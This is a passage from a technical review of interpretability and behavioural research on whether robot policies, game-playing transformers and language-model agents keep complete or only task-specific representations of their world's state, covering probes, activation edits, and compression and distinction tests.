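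A natural extension would keep the scene fixed and change the object named in the instruction. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) uses this design with two other VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. It pairs each of ten scenes with six possible targets and trains linear probes to identify the current target and the scene. The target probe tests whether the representation follows the new instruction, but the scene probe can't measure how much of the scene is represented, because one distinctive object may be enough to identify it. A study could combine the strengths of both designs by probing for the milk's position when the instruction names the milk and again when it names the ketchup.

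*Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows how an instruction can change the encoding of an object. When the model reads a question before an image, probes of an object's image tokens can predict whether the question refers to that object. With control prompts that state no question, the probes perform at chance, as expected, because nothing in those prompts makes one object the answer. The result shows that the model adds information about relevance to its encoding of an object, but not that it removes information about other objects.

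### Edits that make a robot correct itself

An intervention on a robot can work but look like a failure, because the robot may correct for the change. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* describes an edit to the encoded angle of MolmoBot's wrist. For every degree of change, the next movement turned the wrist about a third of a degree the other way. When the researchers repeated the edit at every step, the wrist eventually turned by roughly the full amount in the opposite direction. The robot apparently treated the false angle as an error to correct. By contrast, edits derived from the gripper's output opened or closed the gripper as intended.

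Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) found in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* that a linear probe of the robot model π0.5 estimates how much of a task remains, even for new tasks, but gives no meaningful way to steer the robot. The underlying vision-language model already contained this signal before it was trained on any robot data, so we can't assume that a robot model encodes a fact because its robot training required it.

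### Objects that leave the view

*LIBERO-Occ* (2026) points out that a standard vision-language-action (VLA) model chooses its actions from the current image and instruction alone. According to *Spatial Memory for Out-of-Vision Manipulation in Vision-Language-Action* (2026), these models implicitly assume the target is in view and often fail when it isn't. If a milk carton disappears behind a box, such a model can at best guess where it is, even if it represents everything in the visible scene.

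MolmoBot also receives a camera frame from eight steps earlier, and it uses this and the current frame to infer which stage of a task it has reached. When the researchers froze the arm while it was reaching for an object, the decoded stage shifted towards grasping, and commands to close the gripper rose by 43 percentage points. When they froze it while it was putting the object down, those commands fell by 68 points. The researchers suspect that the arm usually stopped in the demonstrations when the gripper moved, so the model learned to associate a pause with opening or closing the gripper. The model seems to infer the stage from recent movement as needed, instead of storing it.

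Some developers have given robots longer memories. *MemoryVAM* (2026) tests real robots on tasks such as the shell game, where the right choice depends on something the robot can no longer see. Its policy with memory succeeded in 75.0% of shell games, while a policy without memory performed far worse when the current view didn't show how far the task had progressed. *Dual-Stream Memory for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a running summary of the past, trained without reference to a particular task, and also retrieves earlier visual details for the current task. Its average success rate on four real-robot tasks was 62.5%, against 37.5% for the baseline.

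Other systems keep their record of the world outside the policy. *OCC4M* (2026) tracks every object in coordinates fixed to the room and records which objects are inside others. It recalled the right facts in 96.6% of simulated episodes. A system that gave Gemini 3.7 Flash the complete visual history did so in 54.6%, and its success fell to nearly zero in a separate test where the camera's viewpoint changed. Since that system had the full history, its difficulty was probably in working out the state from it. In *Where Memory Belongs*, Dieudonné (2026) argues that the policy should remember repetitions and timing, while an external record should keep track of objects.

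These success rates show that the robots need information about hidden objects and that a good record supplies it, but not whether a policy's activations still encode an object after it disappears from view.

### Comparing memories, training and controls

The studies that looked inside agents differ in how much they can reveal about completeness:

| Study | What the agent carries between steps | Training | Control for complete versus task-specific |
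|---|---|---|---|
| Wijmans and colleagues | recurrent memory | reward | partial: detours compared with the rest of the path |
| Bush and colleagues | recurrent memory | reward | none: controls test whether the network computes and uses plans |
| Taufeeque and colleagues | recurrent memory | reward | none: they compare plans with other contents |
| He and colleagues | no separate memory; it encodes each state afresh | reward, with a learned model | partial: likely actions compared with unlikely ones |
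| Lu and colleagues | nothing beyond the current image | imitation | none: the layout hardly varies |
| *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* | one earlier frame per camera | imitation | yes: named objects compared with unnamed ones |

The recurrent agents seem to keep information they can't easily recover. The blind agents kept the layout of the house, and the Sokoban agents kept their plan. Both learned from rewards, so the training objective alone can't explain why they kept different things. It is still unclear whether imitation leads to sparser representations than reward, because the imitation-trained robots also had less memory and different sensory inputs.

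In *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents*, Potapov (2026) tested language-model agents in hidden mazes, with a transcript that recorded every collision. GPT-5.5 solved about 30% of one set of mazes from the transcript alone and 60% when it wrote notes before each move, though he made only a few runs. Potapov infers that the model doesn't work out the contents of these notes internally. But he didn't probe the model, so the improvement shows only that writing the notes helps.

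To separate the effects of memory and training, researchers could train copies of one recurrent agent by reward and by imitation, each with and without a camera. The rooms would contain some objects the task requires and some it doesn't. Probing the agents for both kinds of object once the objects are out of view would show whether the agents remember the whole room or only the objects they need.

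## Testing from behaviour whether a model's state is complete

Researchers can also test for a complete representation without reading activations. If a model has worked out the state of its world, it should respond the same way to any two histories that lead to the same state. Histories that lead to different states should eventually produce different responses. A probe cannot test either prediction, because the model may not use the state that the probe finds.

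### Equal states and different states

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into two tests. They describe the world as a finite automaton in which some moves are illegal in some states. A model recovers the automaton if, after every history, it allows exactly the continuations that the rules allow.

Suppose a robot starts in Room 1 of a corridor with four rooms. It can step left (L) or right (R), but L is illegal in Room 1 and R is illegal in Room 4. The sequences R and RRL both take it to Room 2, so a model should allow the same continuations after either one. Vafa and colleagues call this *sequence compression*. The sequence RR takes the robot to Room 3, where it can go left twice, which it can't do from Room 2. A model should therefore allow LL after RR but reject it after R or RRL, which is called *sequence distinction*.

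The next move alone can't distinguish Room 2 from Room 3, because L and R are legal in both. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, any two states of the smallest automaton for a world have at least one continuation that is legal from only one of them, but that continuation may be long. A model that predicted the legal moves perfectly after every history would have recovered the automaton, but nearly perfect prediction guarantees much less. In a corridor of 1,000 rooms, a model that always allowed both moves would be right in 998 of them. It would fail every distinction test despite passing every compression test, because it treats every room as the same place.

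To score distinction, Vafa and colleagues list the shortest continuations that separate two states. *Recall* is the share of the true differences that the model also makes, and *precision* is the share of the model's differences that are real. Here is a faulty model of the four-room corridor, judged on continuations of two steps:

| Robot's room | Legal continuations | Continuations the model allows |
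|---|---|---|
| Room 3 | LL, LR, RL | LL, LR, RL, RR |
| Room 2 | LR, RL, RR | LR, RL |

LL is the only sequence that is legal from Room 3 but illegal from Room 2. The model captures this difference, so its recall is 100%. It also wrongly distinguishes the rooms by allowing RR from Room 3 but not from Room 2, so its precision is 50%. The compression test compares two histories that lead to the same state, so a pair scores zero if the model distinguishes between them at all.

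Language models give every move some probability, so the tests need a threshold. Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as allowed if the model gives each move in it a probability above 1%.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions between the pickup and dropoff points of real taxi rides in Manhattan. Each route starts with its origin and destination, followed by a list of compass directions such as "NW". The state is the current intersection (one of 4,580) and the destination. They trained one model on shortest routes, another on shortest routes through maps with street lengths randomly altered to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks.

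To test how the models coped with detours, the researchers replaced some of the turns they proposed with random legal turns:

| | Shortest routes | Routes with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal next turn | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Linear probe finds the intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression precision | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Distinction precision | 35% | 37% | 99% |
| Distinction recall | 20% | 24% | 100% |
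| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 50% of turns replaced | 0% | 0% | 97% |

The first row is rounded, since no model was perfect. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest path for 97% of new pairs of places, and a probe could usually identify the model's location. Yet the model rarely treated two ways of reaching the same intersection as equivalent, and a few detours were enough to make it propose turns that didn't exist.

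The researchers also reconstructed the street map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk model. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added a new one only when a route required it. This map contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. A model with a correct map might also produce false streets through occasional mistakes, so the researchers added errors to true routes at the model's error rate. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one.

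### Othello and logic puzzles

Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on the two Othello networks that Li, Hopkins and colleagues had trained. The network trained on random games scored 98% for compression, 99% for distinction precision and 100% for distinction recall. The one trained on championship games scored 0%, 65% and 27%. When the researchers replaced 10% of the moves with other legal ones, the first network still produced valid games 97% of the time, while the second did so 5% of the time. Here the behavioural results match those from probes, which also recovered the board much better from the network trained on random games.

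In the logic puzzles, three people sit in three seats, and a model reads statements such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1". The state is the set of arrangements that are still possible. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements fixed the whole arrangement, but it passed the compression test for only 21% of states, and its distinction recall was 56%. Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters had the best compression score, 53%. (The paper's text gives 40% as the upper limit, which its own results contradict.) These models are all from 2024 or earlier. CodeLlama's errors with removed objects in the box task are of the same kind as these compression failures, because its answer depends on the wording as well as the arrangement.

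### Whether rare errors matter

One reply is that a model can be incoherent in rare cases and still be a useful approximation. The compression test is strict. For each pair of histories, the researchers sampled 30 continuations, and the model failed the pair if it allowed even one turn after one history but not the other. If each continuation had 25 turns, there would be 750 comparisons per pair, and a model with an independent 1-in-1,100 chance of being inconsistent in each comparison would fail about half the pairs, as the random-walk model did.

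The scores also depend on the threshold. Lowering it from 1% to 0.01% raised the random-walk model's compression score to 79%, and its distinction recall was still 97%. At 0.0001%, compression reached 99% but recall fell to 11%, because nearly everything then counted as allowed.

The random-walk model's success with detours supports the reply, since the model's errors seldom affected its routes. The reply doesn't work for the model trained on shortest routes, which failed almost a third of the time when only 1% of its turns were changed.

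Some of the low scores also reflect what the models learned to predict. A model trained on shortest routes isn't trained to allow a legal turn that leads away from the destination, so its distinction recall would be low even if it had a perfect map. This can't explain its compression errors, since the shortest way onwards doesn't depend on how the driver reached the intersection. But it might explain compression errors in models trained on human games. Karvonen's chess model estimated the players' skill, and two games that reach the same board can suggest different levels of skill. A good predictor should then make different predictions for the two games, so a compression error can also mean that a model keeps more than the board state.

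Another reply is that people would fail such tests too. Neither this study nor Vafa's later one tested people, so the evidence is indirect, from experiments like those on simplified mazes and on people failing to notice that one person had been replaced by another. But a lost driver can read a street sign, while the taxi model receives only a list of turns. A fairer comparison would have people follow such a list without seeing the streets.

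### Forcing chess models into illegal moves

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid the probability threshold by looking only at the model's preferred move. They have an opponent play legal chess moves against the model and try to make it reply illegally. The strongest opponent plays the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to a single illegal reply.

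Of the 24 models they trained, those trained on the largest datasets chose legal moves at least 99.75% of the time on ordinary test games. But the strongest opponent forced an illegal move in 97% of games against a model trained on ten million random games. A model trained on 16 million human games resisted better when games began with familiar openings. After 30 random moves by each side, however, the opponent succeeded 86% of the time, which shows how little the model could rely on the rules alone in unfamiliar positions.

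Balogh and Jelasity also compared the moves with the board that a linear probe decoded. When an opponent tried to maximise the probe's errors, only 2–19% of the illegal moves by the models with the most training data were legal on the decoded board. The rest were illegal even on the decoded board.

They conclude that the decoded board has little causal influence on the next move in most of the models. They compared the change in the final activations that would improve the probe's answer with the change that would improve the predicted move, and found that the two directions were almost at right angles. This is good evidence about the final layer, but a network could use the board in its middle layers and still carry traces of it at the end. Editing the board representation in Karvonen's chess model did change its moves, so similar edits would be worth trying in the middle layers of these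 models.

### Learning a new task from a few examples

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test what a model bases its generalisations on by fine-tuning it on a small new task and seeing how it extends the examples to new inputs. For Othello, they gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned a model on 100 labelled move sequences. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels, then checked whether sequences that led to the same board received the same predictions, and whether predictions for different boards were independent. On each check, a score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

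A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An untrained copy scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training improved neither score. The trained model scored 0.46 at telling apart boards with the same legal next moves and 0.63 at telling apart boards with different ones. The four other kinds of network were also worse at telling boards apart when the legal moves were the same. Models fine-tuned to output the board often produced a wrong board with the same legal moves as the correct one.

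This is consistent with a task-specific representation, even though linear probes can read nearly every disc in Othello-GPT. Researchers train a probe on many positions, so it can detect a fact that makes only a small difference to the activations. A model given 100 examples will probably generalise by whatever differs most in its activations, and after training on legal moves, that may be the set of legal moves. A network can encode the whole board and still group boards by what its original task required. Vafa and colleagues note that an ordinary probe can't show which description of the state a model uses when several are decodable.

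The gap may also arise because boards with the same legal moves probably have more discs in common, and a model with a perfect record of the board might reasonably give similar boards similar labels. Comparing pairs that differ in the same number of discs would test this. Training on the game also helped with less arbitrary tasks. When the new task was to say which colour had more discs, the trained transformer was right 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%, so the model could reuse some of what it had encoded about the board.

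### Orbits without forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues' best-known result concerns planets. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which follows

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The predicted forces were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted them, they found a different one in each of five samples, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). The same search recovered Newton's law from a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

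The researchers made the test fairer by giving the transformer two true forces from each test orbit, which in principle fixes the masses' contribution. No model could infer a light planet's mass from the positions alone, because that mass hardly affects the orbit. The researchers also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion, and it did no better.

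Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute much of the failure to the set-up. Vafa, Chang and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token, so the model had to learn from scratch which positions were close together, and it learned this only roughly. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

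The amount of history in the context then determined what the model learned. With a long context, it fitted an ellipse to the earlier positions and continued the curve. When it could attend only to the most recent positions, it developed a representation of the forces. Over a short enough interval, a planet's last two positions determine the next one, so forces are useful when the model has only those positions. A model with the whole orbit in its context doesn't need them, so its failure on the force task is what we would expect if it had learned only what its first task required.

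### Losing track as the load grows

*World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (Song and Cai, 2026) studies agents that keep a written record of their world. At each step, one call to a language model chooses an action based on the record and another updates the record. A program then measures how well the record matches the true state of the simulator. It does not examine the network's activations.

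In the main environment, the agent moves objects between rooms and containers. The tests varied the number of things to track and the number of conditions linking each subgoal to the current state. Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded with 5 things to track and never with 20 or more.

Song and Cai also checked, across three environments and two models, whether the record failed before the agent took an invalid action. They counted the record as failed once its average agreement with the truth over recent steps fell below half. In 71–78% of the failed runs they analysed, the record failed first, typically two steps before the first invalid action. Both happened at the same step in 22–26% of these runs, and the invalid action came first in at most 3%.

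This result supports the view that agents lose track of the world before they act invalidly, but not that they lose track before they plan badly, because an agent can follow a hopeless plan for many steps without an invalid action. The comparison includes only runs in which both failures occurred. One step before the invalid action, the records still agreed with the true state by 49–58% on average, so a lower cut-off would often have placed the record's failure later. Replacing the faulty record with the true state just before the invalid action would show whether the record causes it.

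The claim of a "phase transition" is weaker than the title suggests. Song and Cai use the term for a large drop in success between neighbouring settings, and they disclaim its strict physical meaning. They also chose the main environment because a pilot study had shown drops of at least 20 percentage points there. Their main grid jumps from 5 to 10, 20 and 40 things to track, and a perfectly smooth decline can look abrupt on such a grid. For example, if success with n things followed

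1 / (1 + e^((n − 14)/2)),

it would be 99% at 5, 88% at 10 and 5% at 20. The results establish a steep decline, but they don't show that state tracking has a capacity limit of its own.

The results also don't clearly support Song and Cai's claim that stronger models fail later. They put the critical number of things at 9.8 for Llama-3 70B, 14.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-4o and 18.9 for GPT-4o mini, although GPT-4o mini is smaller and generally weaker than GPT-4o.

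### Combining probes, interventions and behaviour

Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues combined two of the three methods in *PRAGWORLD* (2026). They changed a few words in a conversation so that the right answer to a question either changed or stayed the same. In their hand-edited set, Llama-3.1-8B answered 74% of the questions about the original conversations correctly, but it got the original and all its edited versions right in only 49% of cases. The researchers then copied activations from edited conversations into the originals to find the layers where the edit affected the answer. They did not probe for the situation itself.

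A combined test could use Othello, where the true state is known:

1. Find Games A and B, which reach the same board by different moves, and Game C, whose board differs from theirs in one disc. The disc should make no difference to the legal moves now, but should decide whether a certain move is legal three turns later.
2. Probe the network for the disc at the end of each game.
3. Continue all three games with the same moves and compare the predictions. They should agree for A and B throughout, and C should differ once the disc matters.
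4. Run Game A again, change the disc in the activations before the continuation begins, and see whether the later prediction changes to match Game C.

A network that passes every step encodes the disc before it's needed, carries it forward and uses it. If the edit has no effect but the network passes the other steps, the network may be recomputing the disc from the list of moves, or the edit may have missed another copy. If the probe succeeds but the predictions don't depend on the disc, the network encodes a fact that it doesn't use, as the chess models seemed to do. If the predictions are right but the probe fails, the network may encode the disc in another form or compute it only when it's needed.
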